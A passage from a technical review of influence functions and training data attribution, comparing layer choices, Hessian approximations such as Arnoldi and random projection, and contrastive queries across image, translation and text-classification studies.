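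The paper therefore proposes comparing influence with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, one trains the finished network to do worse on one example while penalising changes to its parameters and to its predictions on the training set. For five networks on MNIST, the rank correlation of influence was between −0.08 and 0.12 with retraining from scratch, between −0.51 and 0.58 with continued training, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the PBRF. The agreement with retraining was even worse than Basu and colleagues had found, perhaps partly because these experiments removed random examples rather than the most influential ones. The paper found no strong relationship between a network's depth and the size of the five sources.

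Later work has largely adopted this view. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats the PBRF as the quantity its scores estimate, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as a response to the original formula's poor results. But the PBRF doesn't help someone who wants to know what retraining would do. It also doesn't justify using only the last layer, because all the layers can change in the PBRF of a whole network.

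*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) questioned the experiments themselves. They repeated the Iris test 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of width or depth. However, they computed influence on the last layer and retrained only that layer. This is close to logistic regression, where influence is known to work well, so the result is weak evidence about full influence in deep networks.

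On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues got results closer to those of Basu and colleagues. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and it fell sharply in larger networks. Epifano and colleagues attribute this to flaws in how researchers check influence estimates, though they could not establish exactly when the checks fail. In their MNIST experiment, the test loss jumped during retraining, which suggests that the network had left the minimum where the formula applies. They also show two sets of predictions with the same rank correlation, 0.85, but only one set matched the actual changes in loss.

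### Tests on image models since 2025

In recent work, Zhu and Cangelosi judged influence results by eye rather than comparing them with retraining. They found, for instance, that the most helpful training images for a handwritten 0 were other 0s and occasionally 6s. A plain search for similar images could give results that look just as good.

*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* tested whether influence can predict the effect of moving between 1% and 30% of a training image's label to another class. For a small network trained on 2,000 MNIST images, influence's predictions were worse than a constant guess, with an R² of −0.20. Influence predicts the same effect whichever class the label moves to.

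Dorseuil and colleagues recently compared last-layer and full-network influence as part of a search for the training examples most exposed to membership inference, an attack meant to determine whether a model was trained on a given example. Their benchmark was how often an attack succeeded on each example across 200 models trained on random halves of the data. They tried to predict the most exposed examples from a single model, using self-influence on its last layer.

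With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the top 5% of examples by last-layer self-influence contained 62% of the most exposed 1%. The top 5% by training loss contained 54%, and a random 5% would contain about 5%. With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, self-influence found 35% and loss found 24%. Computing influence on the full network took 2.2 hours per CIFAR-10 model, compared with 30 seconds for the last layer, and found fewer of the exposed examples.

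This is weak evidence against full influence, because Dorseuil and colleagues needed a damping value of 10 to make the calculation converge. If damping that heavy outweighs most of the curvature, self-influence becomes little more than the squared length of the gradient. Gradient length alone identified only 37% of the most exposed CIFAR-10 examples.

Their CIFAR-100 result can be reconciled with Feldman and Zhang's, even though both studies look for examples that models treat differently depending on whether they trained on them. Dorseuil and colleagues needed only a useful ranking, and their score includes the model's remaining error, which can still identify unusual examples if the model hasn't fitted them completely. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, some of their ResNet-50 models reached 99% training accuracy, and last-layer self-influence did worse than training loss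 alone. They suggest two possible causes, the near-perfect fit and a cruder approximation of the Hessian. The first would be consistent with Feldman and Zhang's explanation, because the last layer provides little additional information when a network has memorised almost everything.

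## Machine translation: a few layers or one component in place of the whole network

Two studies of German-to-English translation computed influence on part of a network, with opposite results. When Schioppa and colleagues used only the last three layers instead of all of them, their average precision at finding planted errors fell by almost half. Lam, Hasler and Hieber (2022), in *Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering*, got much higher precision from a single component than from the whole network. Schioppa and colleagues were looking for any translation pair that didn't fit the rest of the data, while Lam and colleagues were looking for the training pairs behind one particular mistake.

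A translation network has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. Source and target embeddings turn the tokens entering the encoder and decoder into lists of numbers. The output layer turns the decoder's final representation into a probability for each possible next token. Both teams used Transformer Base, a standard design with about 60 million parameters.

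### The Arnoldi method

Schioppa and colleagues ranked training pairs by self-influence. Like Koh and Liang, they avoided forming H and used only its products with vectors. The Arnoldi method, a standard technique from numerical linear algebra, uses a few hundred of these products to find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply:

1. Pick a random vector with one entry per parameter and scale it to length 1.
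2. Multiply the latest vector by H, estimated on a batch of 512 examples. Subtract whatever lies along the vectors found so far and scale the remainder to length 1, which gives a new vector at right angles to all the others. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Write down how H acts on these vectors in a table of about 200 by 200 numbers, and compute the table's eigenvectors. These are directions that H (approximately) only stretches, each by a factor λ, its eigenvalue. Keep the 10 or 20 directions with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign.
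4. For each example, take the dot product of its gradient with each direction e that was kept. This reduces the gradient to 10 or 20 numbers.
5. Multiply the query's numbers by the training example's, divide by the eigenvalues and add up:

influence ≈ Σ (q · eᵢ)(r · eᵢ) / λᵢ

The method finds the directions of greatest curvature because each multiplication by H stretches a vector most in those directions. The first three steps run only once per network, and took 139 minutes for the translation model. Scoring is then fast because the computer can compute the dot products in step 4 without storing a full gradient.

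Even when computed on all layers, the Arnoldi method only approximates full influence, because it drops the directions with small eigenvalues, to which H⁻¹ gives the most weight. For example, if a gradient has a component of 1 along each of two directions, with λ = 100 and λ = 0.01, these directions contribute 0.01 and 100 to self-influence, respectively. Keeping only the first would miss almost all of it.

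Schioppa and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that small eigenvalues amplify noise. If the estimate of H contains random errors, the variance of the result along a direction with eigenvalue λ grows as 1/λ². They also trained a network of about 3,000 parameters on MNIST, small enough to compute H exactly. With enough directions, Arnoldi was better than the exact Hessian at finding wrong labels, which they attribute to eigenvalues close to zero in the exact H.

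### Random selection and random projection

Schioppa and colleagues compared Arnoldi with two simpler methods that ignore curvature and estimate the gradient dot product at the end of training. Random selection uses only the gradient entries of a few randomly chosen parameters. Random projection takes the dot product of the gradient with a few random vectors, so every parameter contributes to each resulting number.

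The difference matters when a gradient is concentrated in a few parameters. If it is nonzero in only 1% of the network's parameters, a random sample of ten parameters will miss it entirely about 90% of the time. With random projection, the error doesn't depend on how the gradient is spread out. The estimate of the gradient's squared length has a relative standard deviation of √(2/k) for k random vectors, which is 45% for 10 vectors and 14% for 100.

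They first tried both methods on MNIST, with a network of 800,000 parameters. They gave 20% of the training images random labels before training, so guessing gives an average precision of about 20%.

| Method | 10 numbers per example | 100 numbers per example |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 31.2 | 72.6 |
| Random projection | 87.7 | 93.9 |
| Arnoldi | 84.0 | 92.9 |

The exact gradient dot product scored 94.0, so a projection to 100 numbers lost almost nothing. Averaging the dot product over ten checkpoints raised the score to 98.7. An older way of estimating H⁻¹ times a gradient, without reduction to a few directions, scored 95.0 on the full network and 94.8 on 10% of the parameters. These two runs used different numbers of iterations, so they don't isolate the effect of dropping parameters, but the loss can't have been large unless the extra iterations made up for it.

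Projection didn't always have such a clear lead. When the network trained for ten times as long with a penalty on large weights, selecting 100 parameters scored 81.5, projecting to 100 numbers scored 83.4, and the exact dot product scored 97.9. Without the penalty, the network overfitted and all three scored below 45. Using ten checkpoints still scored 72.1, which fits the idea that earlier checkpoints preserve evidence of a wrong label that the finished network has memorised.

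### Finding shuffled translations

Schioppa and colleagues trained a translation network on 6 million sentence pairs. They then drew 4,096 of the pairs at random and shuffled the English sentences in 256 of them, so that these translations no longer matched their sources. They ranked the sample by self-influence and repeated the test on five samples. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 6%.

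| Method | All layers | Last three decoder layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arnoldi, 20 directions | 54.4 | 28.5 |
| Arnoldi, 10 directions | 47.8 | 28.1 |
| Random projection, 20 vectors | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Random projection, 10 vectors | 31.3 | 23.5 |
| Random selection, 100 parameters | 19.7 | 20.1 |

Schioppa and colleagues write that every method got significantly worse on the last three layers, but random selection's average precision rose by 0.4 points, which is less than the noise between runs. This is probably because random selection is limited mainly by having only 100 parameters to work with, whether they come from the whole network or from three layers. Even with 1,000 parameters from the last three layers, its average precision reached only 22.2.

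The large drop is also specific to Arnoldi. With 20 directions or vectors, Arnoldi beat random projection by 26 points on all layers but by less than 3 on the last three. Using only the last three layers therefore reduced accuracy only slightly when the score was a plain gradient dot product, but greatly when it used the directions of sharpest curvature. Those directions may span many layers, in which case three layers would contain only part of each.

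Schioppa and colleagues see their result as support for Feldman and Zhang, who suggested that a network memorises difficult examples before its last layer. But in the translation test, they seem to have shuffled the targets only after training, so the network could not have memorised the shuffled pairs. Its earlier layers must have helped for some other reason, perhaps because their gradients are unusually large when a translation is unrelated to its source.

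The researchers also used self-influence to clean real data. Paracrawl is a collection of 100 million German-English pairs from the web, many of which are not translations. They scored every pair using 10 directions or vectors, trained new networks on the 10% with the lowest self-influence, and measured quality in BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on everything gave 17.8, simple filtering rules gave 22.6, random projection gave 28.6 and Arnoldi gave 30.8. Arnoldi had beaten projection by 16 points of average precision on the shuffled pairs but beat it by only about 2 BLEU points here, because a rough ranking is nearly as good as a better one for throwing out most of a very noisy dataset.

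### Where the last layers did better

Schioppa and colleagues got a different result with a Vision Transformer of 300 million parameters, pretrained on a large photograph collection, which they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They changed the labels of 10% of the images and again ranked the images by self-influence. With 10 directions, Arnoldi's average precision was 64.4 using the top 10% of the parameters (those nearest the output), 62.5 using the top 20% and 57.0 using all of them. For random projection, the figures were 62.3, 61.7 and 59.0.

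The lower layers seem to have added more noise than information. Arnoldi might have got worse because 10 directions describe a whole network less well than they describe a few layers, but random projection also got worse, and its error depends only on the number of vectors. The researchers suggest that the top layers may be enough after fine-tuning, which is plausible because fine-tuning starts from general visual features and mostly has to learn which labels go with them. But the comparison with translation can't show that fine-tuning is the reason, because the task and architecture differ as well as the type of training.

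In their results on this test, Arnoldi beat random projection only with 10 directions and part of the network, although they write that Arnoldi won. Random projection did better with 10 directions on the whole network, and in every comparison with 20. Using the curvature made little difference here, though it helped a lot in translation.

Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, tested whether the choice of layers affects how stable self-influence scores are. They fine-tuned a language model twice on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia, changing the batch size, data order and initial weights between runs. They compared the 10% of training examples with the highest self-influence in each run. The two lists overlapped by 88% when the scores were computed from the last layers, and by 78% with the first layers or all layers. However,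 when they compared a model with 220 million parameters to one with 770 million, the overlap was 42% for the last layers and 68% for the first layers or all layers.

Stable scores can still be inaccurate. Bejan and colleagues shuffled the answers of 10% of the training examples, and the top 30% of examples by last-layer self-influence contained 94% of the shuffled ones, compared with 84% for the first layers. But among 205 examples that experts had checked by hand, none of those with a wrong answer were in the top 20%, and most were in the middle or near the bottom. A choice of layers that is good at finding shuffled answers may therefore do little to find the mistakes that people actually make.

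### Tracing one mistranslation

Lam and colleagues considered a more specific use, in which a provider would find the training pairs that caused a bad translation reported by a customer, remove them and retrain. The query is now the bad translation, and the influential examples should contain the same mistake.

The researchers planted four mistakes in a training set of German-English pairs, translating August as January, Deutschland as Italy, Oktober as December and Türkei as New Zealand. Each time one of these German words appeared, they used the wrong English word with 60% probability. After training, they used between 8 and 30 test sentences for each mistake as queries. They scored training pairs with TracIn at five checkpoints, using cosine similarity instead of the dot product so that long translations wouldn't dominate.

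To save time, they searched a candidate pool instead of the whole training set. For each mistake, they collected pairs containing the original or the wrong word in either language, and added some random pairs, which made between 8,017 and 15,360 in total. Because they selected by the words of the mistake, the pool contained all the planted errors. By their counts, these made up between 12% and 50% of each pool, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.28 at any cutoff. (Precision here is the share of planted errors among the pairs ranked above the cutoff.)

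| Component | Top 1% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Source embeddings | 0.846 | 0.765 |
| Output layer | 0.720 | 0.644 |
| Whole network | 0.503 | 0.442 |
| Encoder | 0.485 | 0.399 |
| Target embeddings | 0.334 | 0.301 |

The target embeddings did barely better than chance. All these figures would be worse on the full training set of about 3 million pairs, which contains far more pairs that could outrank a planted error than the pool does. The test also combines source embeddings with a word search, so the result shows how well the embeddings separate planted errors from other pairs with the same words, not how well they would do without the search.

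### What each component responds to

Lam and colleagues investigated the difference between components by altering a sentence pair and measuring how similar each altered version was to the original. The original pair was the German "Noch kommt Volkswagen glimpflich durch" and the English "Volkswagen gets off lightly". None of the altered pairs were in the training data.

| Change to the pair | Source embeddings | Output layer |
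|---|---|---|
| Unrelated German sentence | 0.006 and 0.013 | 0.437 and 0.401 |
| Unrelated English sentence | −0.149 and −0.120 | −0.017 and 0.011 |
| Exclamation mark in the German | 0.873 | 0.940 |
| Exclamation mark in the English | 0.973 | 0.843 |

The output layer's score is high whenever the English matches, even if the German is unrelated. When the researchers used the other 3,003 test sentences as the unrelated German, the average size of the score was 0.428, compared with 0.021 when the English was unrelated. The source embeddings' scores are close to zero when the German is unrelated. When only the English is unrelated, their scores are small and, in these examples, negative.

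The structure of the gradient explains most of this. A source token's embedding gets a gradient only from sentences that contain the token. If g(w) is the gradient for token w, then for one checkpoint and before normalisation,

source-embedding score = Σ g_query(w) · g_train(w), summed over tokens w in both German sentences

Two pairs with no German tokens in common therefore score zero. When they share a token, the score also depends on g(w), the error signal backpropagated to that token from the decoder, which varies with the English sentence. Two pairs score highly only if they share German words and have similar errors in translating them, as the pairs that translate August as January do.

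In the output layer, the same English word gives similar error signals whatever the German was. One query was a sentence about the 25th of August in which the network had translated the month as January. The three most influential pairs by output-layer gradients all correctly translated the German Januar as January. These pairs may well make the network more likely to write January, but removing them would damage its correct translation of Januar. With source embeddings, the first result was also a correct translation of Januar, in a sentence that shared other words with the query. The second and third were planted errors.

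Components don't contribute equally when their gradients are combined. Lam and colleagues joined the gradients of the source embeddings, target embeddings and output layer, which have the same number of parameters, into one vector. Its precision in the top 1% was 0.722, almost the same as for the output layer alone. A sum over the whole network can likewise hide a useful component if the other gradients are larger.

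### Contrastive queries

The whole network did much better when Lam and colleagues changed the query. The loss on a translation adds up the losses on all its tokens, so a training pair can score highly by helping with any part of the sentence. To isolate the mistake, they took the gradient for the network's wrong translation and subtracted the gradient for a corrected version:

contrastive query = q(wrong) − q(corrected)

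For example, one translation ends in "25 January" and the other in "25 August". The network predicts each token from the source sentence and the tokens before it, so the gradients for everything up to "25" are identical and cancel exactly. The gradients for any tokens after the month cancel only in part, because those tokens follow different words. Since influence is linear in the query's gradient, the new score estimates how a training pair changes the difference between the two losses, and so how much it pushes the network toward "January" rather than "August".

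| Component | Original query, top 1% | Contrastive query, top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Source embeddings | 0.846 | 1.000 |
| Whole network | 0.503 | 0.987 |
| Encoder | 0.485 | 0.985 |
| Output layer | 0.720 | 0.971 |
| Target embeddings | 0.334 | 0.458 |

Choosing a component mattered much less with the contrastive query, as long as it wasn't the target embeddings. This suggests that the whole network's low score on the original query was not mainly an error in measuring influence. The original query was for pairs that make the entire sentence more likely, and a list in which half the pairs are unrelated to the planted mistake may be a reasonable answer to it.

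A simpler method counts the loss only on the wrong word and ignores all other tokens. This raised the whole network's precision to 0.862. Both methods need someone to supply a good corrected translation. Precision for the whole network reached only 0.584 when the subtracted gradient came from a professional translation of the same sentence, which usually differed from the network's translation in many words.

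The improvement was also smaller in a network that used the same weights for its source embeddings, target embeddings and output layer, as many translation networks do. Using only the shared weights still gave higher precision than using the whole network, at 0.660 compared with 0.502 without the contrastive query and 0.891 compared with 0.691 with it.

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, arrived at the same idea for news summaries. They planted swaps such as Belfast for London in the training summaries. On that swap, TracIn had an average precision of 2.05%, compared with 0.60% for guessing. Using a contrastive query and a classifier trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring examples raised the average precision to 86.83%.

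The full method takes a few training steps toward the corrected summaries and, separately, a few toward the wrong ones, then compares each training example's loss under the two resulting models. Its precision was 96.40%, which fell to 17.72% without this contrast. The method needs no gradient for individual training examples, so there is much less reason to leave out layers.

### Copied sentences

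Source embeddings were not the best component for every mistake. In another experiment, Lam and colleagues added to the training data 176,004 pairs in which the "translation" was a copy of the German. The network began to copy sentences instead of translating them, and its BLEU score fell from 29.99 to 17.64. The researchers used 40 test sentences that the network had copied as queries to search a pool of 476,004 pairs, of which 37% were copies.

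In the top 10%, precision was 0.930 with source embeddings, 0.972 with the encoder and 0.994 with the whole network. The copied pairs shared few words with the queries, so the shared tokens that help source embeddings find a mistranslated month were less useful here. Contrastive queries reduced precision to 0.949 for the whole network and 0.708 for source embeddings. These queries subtracted the gradient for a professional translation, which differs from a copy in nearly every word, so the subtraction doesn't isolate anything.

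Lam and colleagues suggest that copying depends on parts of the network beyond the source embeddings. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, found some support for this in a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that they trained on nine languages. They had it translate single words and used a method that divides influence among both training data and layers. The parameters that most encouraged copying were in the attention mechanism of layers 0 to 2. Doubling these weights in the final model almost tripled copying. Halving them reduced copying of the source word and lowered translation accuracy by less than 4 percentage points. Layers 6 to 9 mainly affected which word the model copied.

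In that model, a few low layers had a large effect on copying. If the same is true of translation networks, influence computed on a well-chosen group of layers might find copied pairs as well as influence computed on the whole network. But one would have to know which layers to choose, and the source embeddings, which worked for wrong months and countries, would be the wrong choice for copied pairs.

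### From a ranking to a better model

High precision at the top of a list isn't enough to fix a translation network. Lam and colleagues never retrained after removing the influential pairs, because they couldn't find a reliable rule for how many to remove. The highest score differed widely even between queries about the same mistake. Cutting the list at the largest gap between consecutive scores would have removed an average of one to four pairs per query, when there were hundreds or thousands of planted errors. Removing a fixed share isn't practical either, since nobody knows in advance how many bad pairs there are.

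Ladhak and colleagues did retrain a model, on *New York Times* summaries. They started from 20 summaries that mentioned people who weren't in the article, and corrected these by hand to provide the contrast. With all the training data, 18.05% of the model's summaries had this fault. Removing the 20,000 examples that their method ranked highest lowered the rate to 11.90%, and removing 50,000 lowered it to 5.24%. Removing the same numbers by ordinary TracIn scores left it at 17.16% and 17.86%. The larger removal with their own method also slightly lowered the summaries' overlap with human ones, from 44.54 to 42.51. So a contrastive ranking can be good enough to change what a retrained model does, although the cutoff still has to be found by trial and error.

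### Why dropping layers hurt one search and helped the other

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between self-influence and influence on a separate query. Without the Hessian, self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, so each layer adds a positive amount. A badly matched translation can produce large gradients in many layers, and a score that includes them all uses more evidence. For a separate query, each layer adds q · r, which can be positive or negative and reflects everything the two sentences have in common. Most of that is unrelated to a wrong month, so leaving out layers can remove more noise than signal.

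But outlier detection doesn't always need all layers. The Vision Transformer did better with fewer, presumably because the gradients of its lower layers varied for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. Searches for one pattern don't always need a single component either, as the copied sentences show.

Neither study directly compared the restricted scores with full influence, but Lam and colleagues' figures put a limit on how closely the two rankings can agree. On average, 85 of every 100 pairs in the top 1% were planted errors when influence was computed on the source embeddings, compared with 50 when it was computed on the whole network. Per 100 pairs, the two lists can share at most 50 planted errors and 15 other pairs, so at least 35 must differ.

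Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, directly measured how well single-layer results agree with those from the whole network, though on language models and without the Hessian. For 4,096 pairs of examples, he computed the gradient dot product on a single layer and on all parameters. In GPT-2, the correlation between the two was 0.16 for the token embeddings and 0.38 to 0.90 for the other layers he tested. In BART, which has an encoder and a decoder like a translation network, it was 0.54 for the token embeddings and 0.41 to 0.91 for the other layers. The layers with the highest correlations were in the middle of GPT-2, but in BART one was near the end of the encoder and another was in the decoder.

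Schioppa advises against selecting layers and recommends compressing the gradient of the whole network with newer projection methods. This is good advice for reproducing the full score, but the full score isn't necessarily the best one for a given task. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) used every third layer of LLaMA-2-7B in turn to select training data, then fine-tuned the model on each selection and tested it on exam questions. The data selected using the middle layers was the most useful.

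## Text classifiers: embedding, middle or last layers

The two main studies of layer choice in text classifiers both found the last layer a poor choice when influence scores are added or averaged in the usual way. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the scores should come from the word embeddings. Vitel and Chhabra replied that attention layers in the early and middle parts of the network usually do better. These conclusions seem to contradict each other, but the two studies used the scores for different jobs.

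### The cancellation effect

Ideal TracIn scores sum to the total fall in the query's loss, so many large positive and negative scores can add up to a small change. Yeh and colleagues call this the cancellation effect and argue that it leaves most training examples with large scores, which makes the important ones harder to identify.

To measure it for a group of weights W, they compare how hard the training examples pushed on W with how far W moved:

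C(W) = Σ G(W) / Σ ΔW

Both sums run over checkpoints. G(W) is the step size times the sum of the lengths of all the training examples' gradients on W, and ΔW is the distance W moves between one checkpoint and the next. If one example pushes a weight up by 3 and another pushes it down by 2, the pushes total 5 but the weight moves by 1, so C is 5.

The clearest case is a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output. An ordinary weight gets no gradient from an example whose input to that weight is zero, but a bias gets one from almost every example. Yeh and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to sort AG News stories into four topics. Of its 21,222 parameters outside the embeddings, 102 were biases. The total gradient on the biases was slightly larger than the total on all the other weights, but the biases moved only about a sixth as far. Their cancellation ratio was 16,789,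 compared with 2,555 for the weights.

Yeh and colleagues expect the last layer to have a similar problem. By that point, the network has reduced each text to a few features that help separate the classes, so training on very different texts changes the same weights. The average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients was 0.035 in the embeddings and 0.23 in the last layer.

They judged the scores with removal tests, using the change in the probability of the correct class. Removing the examples ranked most helpful should lower it, and removing those ranked most harmful should raise it. They averaged the change over different numbers of removed examples. Leaving the biases out of TracIn improved the first figure from −0.036 to −0.065 and the second from 0.011 to 0.046, so they left them out from then on. The results by layer were:

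| Layers used | Cancellation ratio | Most helpful removed | Most harmful removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second layer | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third layer | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last layer | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The last layer did badly, and removing the examples its scores ranked most harmful even lowered the probability of the correct class. But the embeddings and the full network nearly tied, so these results barely support Yeh and colleagues' suggestion that including the later layers does harm. Four layers of one small network are also too few to show that the cancellation ratio predicts how good a layer's scores are.

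A high ratio is also not necessarily a defect, because the influence formula assumes that training has reached a point where all the gradients cancel out. A layer that settles early keeps receiving opposing gradients for the rest of training, so its ratio keeps rising, but those gradients may still separate helpful examples from harmful ones.

### TracIn on word embeddings

Yeh and colleagues therefore proposed computing TracIn on the word embeddings alone. Only tokens that appear in both texts contribute to the score, as with the source embeddings in translation.

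BERT-base has 23 million embedding parameters, but two texts typically share fewer than five tokens, so comparing them takes only a few short dot products. This is still slower than using a small last layer. On the AG News network, scoring one pair took 0.4 milliseconds with the embeddings and 0.008 milliseconds with the last layer. For long texts, a variant that keeps only the ten positions with the largest gradients gave results about as good.

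A score based on shared words can still capture meaning, because the gradient reaches the embeddings through all the higher layers and so depends on how the network used the word. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The query was "I think he is very annoying", followed by "I do not like him". For the word "not", the gradient dot product was 0.34 with a pair about finding reading boring and not liking to read. It was −0.12 with a pair in which "not" also marked a negation but the correct answer was the opposite, and −0.05 with a pair containing "not only", which isn't a real negation.

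Texts that share no ordinary words can still score highly, because BERT adds the same start and end tokens to every input and the gradients of these tokens depend on the whole text. With "I do not like him" changed to "I don't like him", the query had no words in common with a pair about someone who finds reading boring and "doesn't love to read", but the start and end tokens alone gave a dot product of 1.15. For an unrelated pair about learning music, their dot product was −0.05.

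The influence score can also be broken down by word. One training comment, labelled non-toxic, contained both "lazy" and "end it". It scored −9.2 for a toxic test comment that called someone lazy, with −7.6 coming from "lazy". For a test comment that encouraged suicide, it scored −3.45, with −3.12 coming from "end".

### Removal tests on BERT

For the main experiments, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on three tasks. One was recognising toxic comments, with 50,000 training examples. For each of 40 test comments, they removed between 10 and 100 training examples and retrained ten times for every number removed. The other tasks were AG News and MNLI, a set of 433,000 sentence pairs for judging whether the second sentence follows from the first.

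They also tried a hybrid score, which keeps the prediction errors from last-layer TracIn but measures similarity by TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. In each cell below, the first number is the change after removing the most helpful examples and the second is the change after removing the most harmful:

| Task and model | Last layer | TF-IDF hybrid | Word embeddings |
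|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, BERT-small | −0.013, 0.023 | −0.067, 0.063 | −0.100, 0.149 |
| AG News, BERT-small | −0.021, 0.028 | −0.090, 0.072 | −0.166, 0.130 |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 0.006, 0.026 | −0.004, 0.005 | −0.198, 0.169 |
| Toxicity, RoBERTa | 0.001, 0.003 | −0.001, 0.006 | −0.030, 0.033 |

The MNLI figures for word embeddings use the ten-position variant. On that task, removing 60 examples chosen by embedding scores changed the prediction more than removing 5,000 chosen by last-layer scores. The RoBERTa result is much weaker. Influence functions on RoBERTa's last layer scored −0.011 and 0.023, with standard deviations of around 0.02, so the advantage of the embeddings could be noise.

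The hybrid's success on two of the tasks suggests that the similarity term causes the last layer's poor results. On the toxicity data, 49 of the 100 examples that last-layer TracIn ranked highest were also in the top 100 by prediction error alone, and only 22 were in the top 100 by similarity. The scores therefore depended mostly on how badly the model fitted each training example, which is the same for every query. One training comment was among the 20 most helpful or the 20 most harmful for 39 of 40 randomly chosen test comments.

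Yeh and colleagues found that TracIn on BERT's embeddings predicts the effect of retraining much better than TracIn on its last layer. They didn't run TracIn on all of BERT's layers, so their results don't show how the embeddings compare with the full network. The MNLI experiment alone took 19,800 rounds of fine-tuning at about 320 minutes each on a specialised chip, or roughly 12 years of chip time.

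To test whether the method depends on shared words, Yeh and colleagues searched only the 5,000 toxicity training comments with the least word overlap with each query. When training had updated the embeddings, no method worked, and removing the supposedly helpful examples slightly raised the probability of the correct class. When they froze the embeddings, embedding scores gave −0.018 and 0.026, compared with −0.006 and 0.010 for the last layer. Without the start token, end token and other common tokens, the embedding scores gave 0.003 and 0.001.

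The gradients in the second test came from parameters that were frozen during training. Such parameters contribute nothing to full influence, so the score must have worked as a measure of similarity that accounts for how the higher layers use each word, not as a measure of influence through the embeddings.

Yeh and colleagues also tried to correct individual mistakes on the toxicity task, using 40 comments that the model had misclassified with moderate confidence. Removing the 50 training examples ranked most harmful by embedding scores fixed the mistake 73% of the time, compared with 33% for influence functions on the last layer. Retraining on the same data with nothing removed fixed it 30% of the time, so using the last-layer scores had hardly any effect. Overall accuracy fell by 0.01% with either method.

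They limit their conclusion to models with a single classification output. They did not test generative tasks or other kinds of data.

### Filtering mislabelled data

Vitel and Chhabra used influence to clean a training set. They worked with RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters), Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. For each task, they took up to 4,500 training examples and flipped 20% of the labels.

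They fine-tuned each model with LoRA adapters on its attention layers and chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They then scored each training example by its average influence on 500 validation examples, removed the 30% with the lowest scores and retrained. They computed influence separately for the word embeddings, each of four groups of attention layers, and the classification head, which is the last layer, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

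Besides TracIn at a single checkpoint, they used two other scores:

- Cosine scoring divides the gradient dot product by the lengths of both gradients.
- DataInf approximates the inverse of the average curvature by averaging the inverses for individual examples, which have a simple formula.

A configuration's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which it gave higher test accuracy than another configuration. On Mistral, the first group of layers (0–7) had the highest win rate for TracIn and cosine scoring, at 0.61 and 0.60. The second group (8–15) was best for DataInf, at 0.60. The classification head had win rates of 0.20 for TracIn and DataInf and 0.09 for cosine scoring. On Qwen, the second and third of the four layer groups were generally the strongest.

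In RoBERTa-Large, by contrast, the last group of attention layers was best for DataInf, at 0.55, and the word embeddings were best for TracIn, at 0.54. Early and middle layers are therefore generally best for the larger models, but not for all of them.

When Vitel and Chhabra averaged the scores, no group of layers beat random removal on Llama. Average test accuracy over the eight tasks was about 76% after random removal, compared with 82% after an ideal filter, which removed every example with a flipped label (20% of the data) and correctly labelled examples making up another 10% of the data.

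Vitel and Chhabra found that many of Llama's wrong labels ranked among the most helpful examples. They suggest this may be because the model is shallower, with 16 attention layers.

They later found an exception among individual adapter matrices. Cosine scores from one matrix in layer 8 or 9 beat random removal, but only with the voting method described below. They had picked those layers for being the best at finding the planted errors, so a good choice existed, but a user without known errors might not have been able to find it.

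### Does cancellation predict a bad layer?

Vitel and Chhabra measured the cancellation ratio at a single checkpoint, on a scale where 1 means no cancellation. They found correlations between the ratio and accuracy after filtering that range from −0.4 to 0.3, with most close to zero. In Llama, the classification head had the lowest win rate for all three scores, even though its average ratio of 3.1 was lower than that of any group of attention layers. The first group of attention layers had the highest ratio, 8.4, and was among the best.

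They also prove that weights with high cancellation can improve a score. For example, a model might have two parameters, with a gradient of (1, 1) for a correctly labelled example and (−0.5, −1) for a mislabelled one. On the second parameter the two gradients cancel, so its ratio is infinite. On the first, their absolute values sum to 1.5 and the gradients themselves sum to 0.5, so its ratio is 3.

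If the query's gradient is (1, 1), the two examples score 1 and −0.5 on the first parameter alone, and 2 and −1.5 with both, which separates them much better. But if the query's gradient is (1, −1), the scores with both parameters are 0 and 0.5, so the mislabelled example ranks higher. The theorem proves only that some query of the first kind exists, and Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that the opposite can happen. Excluding weights with high cancellation is therefore not always best, but the theorem doesn't show that including them usually helps.

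As an alternative, the paper proposes the noise detection rate, the share of planted errors that fall among the 30% of examples with the lowest scores. Random scores would give 30%. Its correlation with accuracy after filtering was between 0.4 and 0.7 for averaged scores, and reached 0.9 for DataInf on Mistral with voting. It avoids retraining, but computing it requires knowing which labels are wrong, so it can help choose layers in advance only on data with planted errors.

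### Voting instead of averaging

An average over validation examples and layers can hide useful information if a few very large scores dominate it. Vitel and Chhabra tried two ways of combining scores that use only their order:

- **Rank:** each validation example and layer ranks all the training examples, and the ranks are added up.
- **Vote:** each validation example and layer gives k votes to the training example with the lowest influence, k − 1 to the next lowest, and so on down to zero. The examples with the most votes are removed. Here k is the number of examples to remove.

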